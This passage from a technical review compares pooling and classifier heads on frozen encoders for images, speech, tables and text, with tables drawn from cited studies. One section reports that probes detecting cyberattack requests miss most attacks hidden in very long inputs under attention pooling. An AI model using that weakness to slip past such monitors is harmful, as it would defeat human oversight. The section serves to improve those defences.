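The 3.5% is lower than the head's ordinary accuracy because the swaps in the paired test preserve the number of objects of each colour and each shape in the scene. A classifier that only counts them would give both images the same answer and fail every pair. The MLP on the average seemed to count, since its accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the added decoys had the other possible target shape. Attention pooling's accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.6%.

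Attention pooling had a similar but smaller advantage on photographs. Each pair of questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the upper and lower of two animals. Averaging got both answers right in 4.3% of pairs, against 2.3% for a classifier given only the questions. Attention pooling reached 17.0%, and pooling inside the correct object's box reached 33.0%. Here the head computed its query from the question, so it could attend to different patches for each one. On average it spread its attention over the equivalent of about five patches.

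### Large gains on some image encoders and small gains on others

Averaging loses less information in ordinary photo classification because the main object often fills much of the picture. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* measures how much attention pooling still gains over a linear head on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training photographs. The paper tests a wide range of frozen encoders, usually with 32 queries for attention pooling. The linear head reads the CLS vector, or the averaged patches for DiT and SigLIP.

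| Encoder | Linear head | Attention pooling | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 | 36% |
| SimMIM ViT-B | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 | 28% |
| MAE ViT-B | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 | 24% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 | 14% |
| DINO ViT-B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 | 2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 0.8 | 5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 84.0% | 84.4% | 0.4 | 3% |
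| SigLIP ViT-L | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 | 13% |

MAE and SimMIM learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and DiT learned to generate images by removing noise. None of these tasks requires a single vector that summarises the image. But DINO and its successors train the CLS vector directly, partly by making it similar across different crops of the same image. The gains were also small for the larger versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, at 0.4 and 0.5 points.

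The encoders with small gains also started from higher accuracy, so a ceiling effect could explain some of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. MAE ViT-L and DINO started within 1.3 points of each other, yet attention pooling removed 14% of the errors for MAE and 2% for DINO. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the two encoders differ in size as well as pretraining.

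A large gain also doesn't mean that the encoder suits the task. DiT improved the most and still finished last, at 57.0%.

The choice of layer matters too. On MAE ViT-B, the linear head scored 67.7% at the last layer, the twelfth, but only 45.8% at the sixth. Attention pooling still reached 69.6% at the sixth layer and did best at the tenth, with 75.9%. A linear head on the summary vector would therefore understate how much information the middle layers contain.

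### Where the gain comes from

The paper also changes one part of the head at a time on MAE ViT-B, which helps to locate the gain.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the patches | 66.7% |
| Average, with a linear map added | 68.0% |
| One query | 71.8% |
| Twelve queries, no value map | 72.1% |
| Twelve queries with the value map | 75.1% |

Replacing plain averaging with a single learned set of weights over the patches added 5.1 points. (The one-query head in the table also applies a linear map to the tokens before scoring them, but it reached 71.7% without that map.) Twelve queries with a value map added another 3.3 points. Without the value map, each query can pass on only its own fixed block of 64 features, and the extra queries hardly helped.

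Adding a linear map to the average gains 1.3 points. Two linear steps amount to one, so the map doesn't make the head more flexible, and the gain must come from training. *Attention, Please!* tunes the learning rate on smaller datasets but fixes it at 0.1 on ImageNet, which may suit some heads better than others. A difference of about a point between two heads in this experiment could therefore be an effect of training, but the 5.1-point gain from the first query is harder to explain this way.

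Adding queries raised accuracy more than making the head more flexible, and twelve queries with no hidden layer did better than either of two heads with an MLP. One of these replaced the single query with an MLP for scoring patches, which raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% but added nearly 1.2 million parameters. The other, taken from the video encoder V-JEPA, puts an MLP block after the attention pooling and reached 74.1%.

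The number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage either, since one attention head beat the linear head with about a quarter as many. It had 48 queries but reduced the pooled vector to 96 numbers before classification. On ImageNet, most of a linear head's parameters come from multiplying the width of the vector by 1,000 classes, so a narrower vector saves far more than the queries cost:

| Part | Linear head | Small attention head |
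|---|---|---|
| Queries | none | 48 × 768 = 36,864 |
| Value map | none | 768 × 96 = 73,728 |
| Classifier with biases | 769 × 1,000 = 769,000 | 97 × 1,000 = 97,000 |
| Total | 769,000 | 207,592 |
| Accuracy | 67.7% | 70.3% |

Another test checked whether the heads gain by putting more weight on the labelled object. It replaced one query's learned weights with equal weights and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy tended to fall further when the query had put more of its weight inside the box around the object. This is a correlation, but it is what you would expect if averaging diluted the object with background.

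Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, found an even larger gap on MAE. Averaging reached 58.1% on ImageNet, and attention pooling reached 67.7%. They trained for five epochs (passes through the training data), whereas *Attention, Please!* uses 90. Their scores are lower than that paper's by 8.6 points for averaging but only about four for attention pooling. The optimisers also differed, so training length may not be the only cause, but part of the 9.6-point gap probably reflects a linear head that hadn't finished training.

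### When the summary vector is the better input

Wang and Zhang also tested their heads on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images per species. The best input there depended on the encoder.

| Head | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, CLS vector | 28.9% | 89.5% |
| Linear, averaged patches | 19.4% | 68.6% |
| Recurrent network over patches | 18.8% | 59.8% |
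| Transformer over patches, about 3 million parameters | 70.1% | 87.3% |

With MAE, the transformer head more than doubled the accuracy of the best linear head, even with only 30 images per species. With DINOv2, logistic regression on the CLS vector beat every head that read the patches. It beat averaging the patches by 21 points, so a study that compared attention pooling only with averaged patches would have given a very different impression of DINOv2.

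The patch-reading heads in this experiment received more numbers than the linear head, but not the CLS vector, the only one that DINOv2 had trained as a summary. A head that received both the patch vectors and the CLS vector might have matched or beaten 89.5%. The result also didn't hold on every dataset. On photographs of cars, again with DINOv2, the larger transformer head scored 89.8% and the linear head on the CLS vector scored 87.5%.

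Wang and Zhang used the same learning rate for every head and no weight penalty. The linear heads' MAE scores of 19% and 29% are therefore hard to trust, since a properly fitted logistic regression might have done much better. The larger heads also had little protection from overfitting. Several heads that read the patches in a fixed order fitted the MAE training labels closely but scored only 7% to 11% on new birds.

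### One token against a whole chain of reasoning

A similar problem arises in language models, where a linear head often reads the vector of one chosen token instead of an average. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how early a model's eventual answer can be read from its activations when it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. The heads had to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, would finally choose on general-knowledge questions. The team tested the heads at every point in the text and averaged the results.

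The attention head scored 87.98% and the linear head 31.85%, compared with about 28% for chance. An attention head trained on random labels scored 28.24%, so this type of head could not score well without a real link between activations and answers.

The two heads behind the 56-point gap had very different inputs. At each point in the text, the attention head could use all the tokens so far, including the question, while the linear head could use only the current token. Boppana and colleagues explain that a model is unlikely to keep its answer in every token's vector throughout a long text. If the vector for a comma doesn't contain the answer, an MLP on that vector would fail too.

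A linear head on the average of all tokens so far would have been a more informative baseline. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the earlier tokens and how much from learning to weight them. In the 200-token example, averaging works poorly but still better than picking a token at random.

The tuning also favoured the attention head. Boppana and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight penalties for that head, then reused the best settings for the linear head. These settings can matter a lot, since even the attention head scored only 25.5% with the smallest learning rate. The paper also reports test accuracy at the best layer and setting, so the 87.98% is slightly optimistic. A separate search would probably have improved the linear head somewhat, but no settings can recover an answer that is missing from most single tokens.

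### What happens when inputs get longer

An attention head that learns to find a phrase in short texts can miss it in long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered this with heads that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the heads on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests inserted into huge amounts of ordinary code and on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

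They compared averaging and attention pooling with a rule based on the maximum. Each of its $M$ parts scores every token with a learned vector $v_j$ and keeps only the highest score:

$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_t \; v_j \cdot g(h_t).$$

Here $g$ is a small MLP that processes each token separately. The attention heads contain the same kind of MLP, but the linear head on the average has no MLP, so the fairest comparison of pooling rules is between attention and the maximum.

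| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear head | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in short windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention beat averaging by only a few points on short prompts, and both missed most of the attacks on long ones. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so each additional token takes some of the weight. In the earlier example, a query that doubles the feature gives the raised token 94% of the weight among 200 tokens. Among 100,000 tokens, the same query gives it only about 3%, and the harmless tokens share the rest.

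Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but causes false alarms on long inputs. The largest of 200 noise values averages about 2.7, and the largest of a million averages about 4.9. A threshold that works well on short prompts can therefore be too low for long ones. With 20 parts instead of the default number, the maximum rule raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

A good compromise was to take the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keep the highest. Each window has the same number of tokens however long the prompt is, and a single noisy token has less influence than when the head takes the maximum over single tokens. Training an attention head on long prompts worked about as well, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

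Poor training settings may also have weakened the linear head. On a separate group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear head had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression from earlier work and 0.975 for their attention head. They attribute the difference between the two linear results to training settings chosen for much larger heads. Poor fitting could explain some of the gap on short prompts, but it probably doesn't explain the rise in missed attacks from 14% to 99%, because the same trained head produced both figures.

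### Heads that read tokens in order, with few labels

Neither averaging nor the attention pooling described above uses token order directly, although the encoder's vectors may carry some information about position. A recurrent head reads the tokens in order and updates an internal state at each step. Researchers use such heads on speech frames and text.

*All in the Head?* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, trains a small recurrent network called an LSTM on top of a frozen text encoder, using few labels. It reports that recurrence, attention and extra training examples made by replacing words with synonyms each improve accuracy. The complete head, which has a few million parameters, also outperforms simpler versions.

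This seems to conflict with the results on single vectors, where MLP heads did worst when labels were scarce. The two findings are compatible if the recurrent head gains by reading every word's vector, which a head on one embedding can't do. But a recurrent head that beats simpler versions of itself may not beat a well-tuned logistic regression. The synonym examples also complicate the comparison, because a linear head could train on them too.

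Extra training examples can raise accuracy even when the head doesn't become more complex. *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that, with 1 to 25 labels per class, training with added altered copies of the frozen features gave higher accuracy than training either an attention-pooling head or an L2-penalised linear head without them. A fair test of a recurrent head would train every competing head on the same extra examples.

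A recurrent head's advantage on a large dataset can disappear on a small one. Wang and Zhang's recurrent head reached 69.3% on ImageNet with MAE, 11 points above averaging. On CUB, with about 30 images per species, it reached 18.8%, below both linear heads. These results come from images rather than text, and a stronger weight penalty might have helped.

Attention pooling may need fewer labels than a recurrent network if it has fewer parameters to fit. The recurrent head in *All in the Head?* has a few million parameters, whereas attention pooling with 32 queries and a value map adds about 614,000 at a width of 768. *Attention, Please!* trains heads on 5% of ImageNet, or about 64 photographs per class, using MAE ViT-B. Attention pooling reached 60.9% accuracy and closed about three-quarters of the gap between the linear head and full fine-tuning, compared with about half when trained on all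 the labels. The 5% subset still contains about 64,000 labelled photographs, far more than most few-label studies use.

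## Does the choice of head change which encoder ranks first?

The choice of head often changes which encoder ranks first. In the main study of speech encoders, using different heads changed the leader on five of seven tasks, although some leads were tiny and the encoder with the best average rank stayed the same. The ranking of tabular encoders reversed more sharply on a task that requires a function a linear head can't express. Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should therefore use stronger heads.

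### Nine speech encoders, two sets of heads

SUPERB, a speech benchmark from 2021, fixes one simple head for each task. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) tested whether encoder rankings depend on those heads, using nine frozen encoders. Eight were the Base (about 95 million parameters) and Large (about 315 million) versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2vec. The ninth was DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT with 23.5 million parameters.

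Four of the seven tasks were speech recognition in read English (LibriSpeech), spontaneous English (Buckeye), Welsh and Basque. The other three were deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, recognising one of four emotions, and sorting requests to a home assistant into 18 kinds, such as "calendar" or "alarm" (intent classification).

The first set of heads followed SUPERB. For emotion and intent, these heads averaged the vectors over time and applied a linear layer. The second set came from strong published systems for each task. Every head learned how much weight to give each of the encoder's layers.

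To compare the two orders, the team used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between encoder $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ encoders,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Parameter counts in the table are for heads on Base encoders.

| Task | First head | Second head | Rank correlation | Leader, first head | Leader, second head |
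|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Recurrent, 39.9M | Conformer, 11.2M | 0.97 | Data2vec Large | Data2vec Large |
| Buckeye | Recurrent, 39.9M | ContextNet, 32.4M | 0.56 | wav2vec 2.0 Large | WavLM Large |
| Welsh | Recurrent, 40.3M | Small dense network, 1.9M | 0.62 | Data2vec Large | WavLM Large |
| Basque | Recurrent, 40.3M | Small dense network, 1.9M | 0.15 | wav2vec 2.0 Large | WavLM Large |
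| Same speaker? | X-vector, 7.0M | ECAPA-TDNN, 9.2M | 0.75 | WavLM Large | WavLM Base+ |
| Emotion | Linear, 3,100 | ECAPA-TDNN, 7.3M | 0.34 | WavLM Large | HuBERT Base |
| Intent | Linear, 13,800 | Recurrent, 42M | 0.66 | WavLM Large | WavLM Large |

The paper's rank correlation of 0.34 for emotion is probably too high. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.22, but its published accuracies give 0.22 for the rank correlation and 0.34 for Pearson.

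The second head was larger only for speaker verification, emotion and intent, so the paper's argument for larger heads depends on those three tasks. With the second head, average speaker verification error fell from 5.2% to 2.8%, while average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0% on emotion and from 62.1% to 79.0% on intent. On Welsh, where the second head had about a twentieth as many parameters as the first, the word error rate rose from 50.6% to 74.5%.

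Nine encoders are too few to measure a rank correlation precisely. For the correlation of 0.66, an approximate 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.92. A single encoder can also change the result substantially. On Basque, wav2vec 2.0 Large went from first to last, and this change accounts for 64 of the 102 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without that encoder, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.64.

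Some changes of leader were also slight. WavLM Base+ came first in speaker verification with an error of 1.76%, against 1.77% for WavLM Large. On Buckeye, the leader changed only when the system had no separate language model to help choose the words, and with one, WavLM Large came first under both heads. WavLM Large also had the best average rank over the seven tasks with either set of heads, at 2.1 and 1.6. It would therefore have been the choice for a single all-round encoder either way, though perhaps not for an emotion classifier.

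LibriSpeech was the exception, as its encoder ranking stayed stable. Even a third head, ContextNet, gave almost the same order (correlation 0.98). Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are biased towards LibriSpeech because it is a prominent benchmark and its recordings are regularly in the pretraining data.

### Large encoders lost much of their lead

On intent, the Large encoders beat their Base versions by an average of 14.2 points with a linear head and 3.3 points with the recurrent head. The lead shrank partly because all the scores rose, leaving fewer errors to remove. But it also shrank as a share of the Base versions' errors, from 33% to 15%.

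On the emotion task, all four Large encoders beat their Base versions with the linear head. With ECAPA-TDNN, a convolutional network with attention, as the head, only WavLM Large still beat its Base version. HuBERT Base, for example, scored 78.2% with this head, while HuBERT Large scored 71.5%.

In speaker verification, the Base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors than the Large versions with the first heads, although the paper's summary describes the Large encoders as consistently better with those heads. DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN had an error of 2.85%, slightly below the 2.98% of WavLM Large with the simpler head, even though WavLM Large has more than 13 times as many parameters.

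Running the encoder takes most of the computation, so the larger head added a negligible amount for emotion and speaker verification. A small encoder with a strong head may therefore roughly match the accuracy of a large encoder with a weak head while using less computation. On emotion and intent, though, DistilHuBERT with the second head was three to four points below WavLM Large with the linear head.

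These results can't show how much the second head's extra flexibility mattered, because for emotion and intent the first head received only an average over time, while the second had access to every frame in order. The gap may have shrunk because large encoders gather more of the relevant information into each frame, where averaging preserves it, whereas with small encoders the head has to do more of the gathering. A linear head with attention pooling would have helped to test this.

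### The same heads on spectrograms

A better score with a strong head might come from the head alone. To check this, Zaiem and colleagues trained the same heads on mel spectrograms, which are hand-built features. Subtracting those results from the encoders' average measures the advantage of using a pretrained encoder.

| Task and head | Spectrogram | Average of nine encoders | Advantage in points |
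|---|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy, linear | 12.6% | 62.1% | 49.5 |
| Intent accuracy, recurrent | 42.3% | 79.0% | 36.7 |
| Emotion accuracy, linear | 48.5% | 67.7% | 19.2 |
| Emotion accuracy, ECAPA-TDNN | 65.7% | 73.0% | 7.3 |
| Speaker error, x-vector | 9.28% | 5.20% | 4.08 |
| Speaker error, ECAPA-TDNN | 3.41% | 2.78% | 0.63 |

With the recurrent head, the encoders' advantage in points shrank on all three tasks. The share of errors they removed fell from 37% to 21% on emotion and from 44% to 18% on speaker verification, but rose from 57% to 64% on intent. By this second measure, the recurrent head didn't make the encoder less useful for intent, even though the head learned a good deal from spectrograms by itself.

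Speaker verification is the least favorable task for pretrained encoders. ECAPA-TDNN on spectrograms made fewer errors than eight of the nine encoders with the x-vector head. When the encoders also used ECAPA-TDNN, two encoders, HuBERT Large and Data2vec Base, still did worse than the spectrogram.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this control. A head that does well without an encoder is poorly suited to telling encoders apart. But for a user who could train ECAPA-TDNN on spectrograms anyway, an encoder adds much less than the x-vector results suggest.

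### Different layers and unfamiliar recordings

The two emotion heads also used different layers of the encoder. The linear head relied on one layer near the top, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weight over several and, for Data2vec, mainly used the first two. Zaiem and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training each head with fixed layer weights, either those it had learned earlier or those the other head had learned. The table gives average accuracy over four encoders.

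| Head | Layer weights from the linear head | Layer weights from ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 68.6% | 73.4% |

Changing only the head gained 1.1 points on average, and then changing the layers gained another 4.8. The linear head gained nothing from the new layers, so most of the improvement required both the stronger head and layers that suited it. Changing only the head did not always help. On WavLM Large, ECAPA-TDNN with the linear head's layers scored three points below the linear head.

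In a test by Zaiem and colleagues, the larger head generalised better than the linear one, contrary to the common argument that simple heads should generalise better because a large head can overfit a small labelled dataset. They applied trained emotion classifiers to new collections of recordings without further training. On acted English speech, average accuracy over three encoders was 46.4% with the linear head and 49.4% with ECAPA-TDNN. On speech in other languages, the averages were 21.0% and 32.2%. Random guessing among the four emotions would average 25%, so the linear head did worse than chance on those languages. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that it may have relied more on what people said than on how they said it.

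Speaker verification showed the same pattern on recordings of Chinese celebrities. ECAPA-TDNN lowered the error from 19.3% to 17.3% on speech and from 40.7% to 34.5% on pairs that included singing, where chance is 50%. These tests cover only a few encoders and two tasks, but they don't support the idea that the simpler head is safer.

### Encoders built for a particular head

A benchmark's head could also influence how developers design encoders. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, worked out what an ideal encoder would look like for a given head. Suppose that treating altered versions of an image as equivalent sorts all possible inputs into $K$ groups, and that a later task may give any label to any group. For a linear head to solve every such task, the embedding must use at least

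$$d \ge K - 1$$

dimensions.

Four groups, such as cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, can be split into two classes in several ways. In two dimensions, no arrangement of the groups lets a straight line separate the classes in every split. If the groups sit at the corners of a square, a line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem. In three dimensions, the groups can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can then separate the classes in any split. A sufficiently flexible head could do this in one dimension, because it could cut a line into as many intervals as it needed.

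The theory predicts that wider embeddings improve a linear head's accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, widening the embedding from 512 to 2,048 numbers raised linear-head accuracy from 45.8% to 47.6% with one of the paper's pretraining methods and from 45.5% to 47.9% with another. The gains were smaller with an MLP head.

Dubois and colleagues also pretrained encoders for each kind of head. For an MLP head, they placed an MLP of the same design on top of the encoder during pretraining.

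| Encoder pretrained for | Head used for the test | All labels | 10 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Linear | 45.9% | 25.3% |
| Linear head | MLP | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| MLP head | MLP | 47.5% | 26.1% |

With all labels, the MLP head scored half a point higher than the linear head on the same encoder. Pretraining the encoder for the MLP head added another 1.1 points. The table doesn't include an encoder pretrained for an MLP head but tested with a linear one, so it doesn't show that the choice of head would change which encoder ranks first.

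Encoders can also swap places without anyone designing them for a head, as when the larger MAE encoder overtook DINO under attention pooling.

### Tabular encoders scored with both heads

*TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 table encoders on 16 tasks. The embeddings can represent a row, a column or a whole table. For tasks that need a trained classifier, the paper fits both a linear head and an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, then averages the two scores. Both heads use the same embeddings, so this is a cleaner test of head flexibility than the speech study.

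The ranking of encoders was consistent across heads when the task was to predict a missing column from a row's embedding. TabICL, used here to produce embeddings, came first overall. BERT, a general text encoder, was best at recognising a column's type with both heads (F1 of 92.4% with the linear head and 92.8% with the MLP).

The choice of head changed how the encoders ranked on record linkage, the task of deciding whether rows from two tables describe the same thing. The largest reversal was on four datasets of product listings.

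| Encoder | Linear head, F1 | MLP head, F1 | Average of the two | Cosine similarity, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.093 | 0.379 | 0.236 | 0.390 |
| GTE | 0.072 | 0.550 | 0.311 | 0.511 |
| TransTab | 0.041 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.567 |

BERT had the highest linear score of the 14 encoders tested and TransTab had the highest MLP score. The reason lies mainly in the way the head receives a pair of rows. It gets their embeddings $u$ and $v$ side by side, so a linear head computes

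$$s(u,v) = a\cdot u + b\cdot v + c .$$

Now take two products, each listed in both tables. For any weights,

$$s(u_1,v_1) + s(u_2,v_2) = s(u_1,v_2) + s(u_2,v_1).$$

The pairs on the left are matches and those on the right aren't, so, as with exclusive-or, no threshold can classify all four correctly. The linear head can learn that some products are more likely than others to have a match, but not whether two particular rows agree. Cosine similarity compares the rows and needs no training. It averaged 0.365 over all 16 linkage datasets, against 0.166 for the linear head and 0.330 for the MLP.

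Ranking encoders by their linear scores on this task is therefore a poor measure of how well they represent products. A linear head could compare the rows too if it were given the elementwise products $u_i v_i$. Across all 16 datasets, the linear and MLP rankings still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.80, although the top-ranked encoder changed.

Averaging the two heads' scores doesn't settle which ranking is right. On the product listings, the linear scores are all so low that the average is roughly half the MLP score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging lowers the scores of encoders whose information requires a nonlinear head to extract, and they also publish the separate scores.

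### The dispute over benchmark heads

One argument for a fixed simple head is that it makes the comparison fair, because no team can win through a better classifier or more tuning. Pang and colleagues add that many organisations compute embeddings once, reuse them for many tasks, and lack the resources to build a complex model for each. An encoder that needs a complex head to perform well is less useful to these organisations, so the benchmark should give it a lower score.

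Simple heads are also stable and take little compute. A linear head has few settings to get wrong, and scores from different years remain comparable. *OpenBEATs* (2025), which introduces an audio encoder, uses linear heads to avoid variation caused by fine-tuning. Compute matters even with simple heads. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) ran most of its encoders on only four SUPERB tasks, based on earlier evidence that a subset preserves the ranking.

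The opposing case is that a simple head is itself a choice, and encoders adapt to it. A benchmark reports the lowest error that one family of heads, $\mathcal{F}$, can reach on top of an encoder $\phi$:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} E(f \circ \phi).$$

A user cares about the lowest error an encoder can reach with any head they have the resources to run. Zaiem and colleagues argue that developers may abandon an encoder that does badly with the official head but would do well with another. They also argue that a weak head forces the general encoder to do task-specific work. The encoder then has to be larger, which adds computation for every user on every input. They warned in their first paper on the subject, *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023), that this could make speech encoders needlessly large.

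There is good evidence that benchmarks with linear heads create an incentive to build larger encoders. On emotion and intent, large encoders led with linear heads, but stronger heads shrank or reversed that lead. The work on idealised representations shows why linear heads favour width. But neither study shows that benchmarks caused developers to build larger encoders. Developers also had other reasons, such as better speech recognition. On LibriSpeech, Large encoders beat Base ones with all three heads.

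Letting every team choose its head is difficult in practice. SUPERB had two tracks that allowed this, one of which limited the head's size, but both were still empty in 2023. Removing the head altogether didn't work well either. Zaiem and colleagues judged whether two recordings had the same speaker directly from the similarity of their vectors, and the resulting ranking of encoders had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the ranking under ECAPA-TDNN. HuBERT Large came first in one ranking and last in the other.

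### Audio benchmarks since 2025

*X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 audio encoders with a trained head and with nearest neighbours, which has no weights to fit. The paper describes the trained head as both an MLP and linear. Dasheng had the highest average with the trained head and CED with nearest neighbours, while HuBERT fell from fourth to last. The averages aren't directly comparable, because nearest neighbours covered only 16 of the 22 tasks. The omitted tasks include speech recognition, on which sound-event encoders such as CED scored zero.

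A competition at the speech conference Interspeech went further, replacing the linear heads of its previous edition with a language model of 135 million parameters (Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*). The language model receives the frozen encoder's output through a small trained layer and writes the answer as text, even for classification. The stated aim was to find good encoders for language models that process sound, so the change wasn't simply a response to the criticism of linear heads. *JASPER* (2026) has since used the same system to evaluate a new encoder.

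The top three classification entries all used encoders that their developers had already trained together with a language model. Dinkel and colleagues conclude that such training is the most effective way to build a general audio encoder. That may be true, but these encoders were also the best prepared for the competition's head, which could explain their ranking too. The two explanations are hard to separate without scores for the same entries under a linear head.

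*Fusion Embedding* (2026) suggests that it matters whether an encoder was previously trained to feed a language model. In an earlier comparison that attached small MLPs to frozen audio encoders, the Whisper family, trained for speech recognition, scored 9 to 12 points below sound-event encoders at matching sounds with captions. When *Fusion Embedding* passed the encoders' output to a frozen language model instead, a Whisper-family encoder ranked the correct caption in its top ten 63.1% of the time, against 46.9% for Dasheng. That Whisper-family encoder had already been trained to feed a related language model, but it was also a different and much larger encoder than the Whisper model in the earlier comparison. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't separate the effect of this earlier training from that of size.

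SUPERB remains in use alongside these newer tests. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) uses it to assess the early layers of two language models. The paper separates results for tasks that average the frames from results for tasks that use every frame, so a single score at least doesn't hide a difference in access to the tokens.

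## How much of the score belongs to the representation?

When a linear head scores well, the head itself, the labels and simple properties of the input all contribute, so the score alone doesn't show how much the encoder contributed. The encoder's apparent share depends on what it is compared with. Tests with untrained encoders, random labels and plain descriptions of the input help estimate that share, but researchers disagree about what some of these tests measure.

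### Two classifiers, with and without pretraining

Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?*, trained two classifiers with and without pretraining. One was logistic regression on either counts of words and short phrases or the average of a frozen BERT encoder's token vectors. The other was BERT itself, a transformer with 110 million parameters, which they trained on the task from either random or pretrained weights.

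The table shows accuracy on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, averaged over training sets of 100 to 1,000 reviews.

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.84 | +0.09 |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | +0.37 |
| Gain from the transformer | −0.25 | +0.03 | |

Going from the top-left result to the best one adds 12 points, but there is no unique way to divide them. If pretraining comes first, it gets 9 points and the transformer gets 3. If the transformer comes first, it gets −25 and pretraining gets 37. The two orders disagree because of the interaction between the factors:

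$$(0.87 - 0.50) - (0.84 - 0.75) = 0.28 .$$

The split would be the same in either order only if the interaction were zero. Averaging the two orders gives 23 points to pretraining and −11 to the transformer. These add up to 12, but the averages don't show that the transformer was slightly better once both classifiers had pretraining.

The pretrained classifiers also differed little on the other three datasets when labels were scarce. Both reached 0.79 on tweet sentiment. On toxic comments from Wikipedia, F1 was 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.51 for the transformer. On those from the Civil Comments platform, it was 0.32 for logistic regression and 0.26 for the transformer.

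These comparisons change the features as well as the classifier. The transformer reads every token and updates all the encoder's layers, so its 3-point lead on IMDB doesn't measure what a more flexible head would add to the frozen embedding. Of the two classifiers without pretraining, one received word counts and the other had to learn word vectors from scratch. Poor training settings may also have held back the transformer trained from random weights, which reached only 0.53 on IMDB even with the full training set, while logistic regression on word counts reached 0.89.

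| Full training set | Word counts, logistic regression | Frozen BERT, logistic regression | Transformer from random weights | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Tweets, accuracy | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia comments, F1 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Civil Comments, F1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

With all the labels, fine-tuned BERT pulled ahead on three of the four datasets. For logistic regression on IMDB film reviews, frozen BERT features had a 9-point advantage over word counts with up to 1,000 labels, but none with the full set. They also did worse than word counts on both sets of toxic comments. A likely reason is that a head with enough labels can learn which words matter, while averaging BERT's vectors obscures information about individual words.

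### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful head reads a label from the encoder or learns the task itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where the head gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a head can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined

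$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table shows results on the first layer of ELMo, a text encoder built from recurrent networks.

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
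| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

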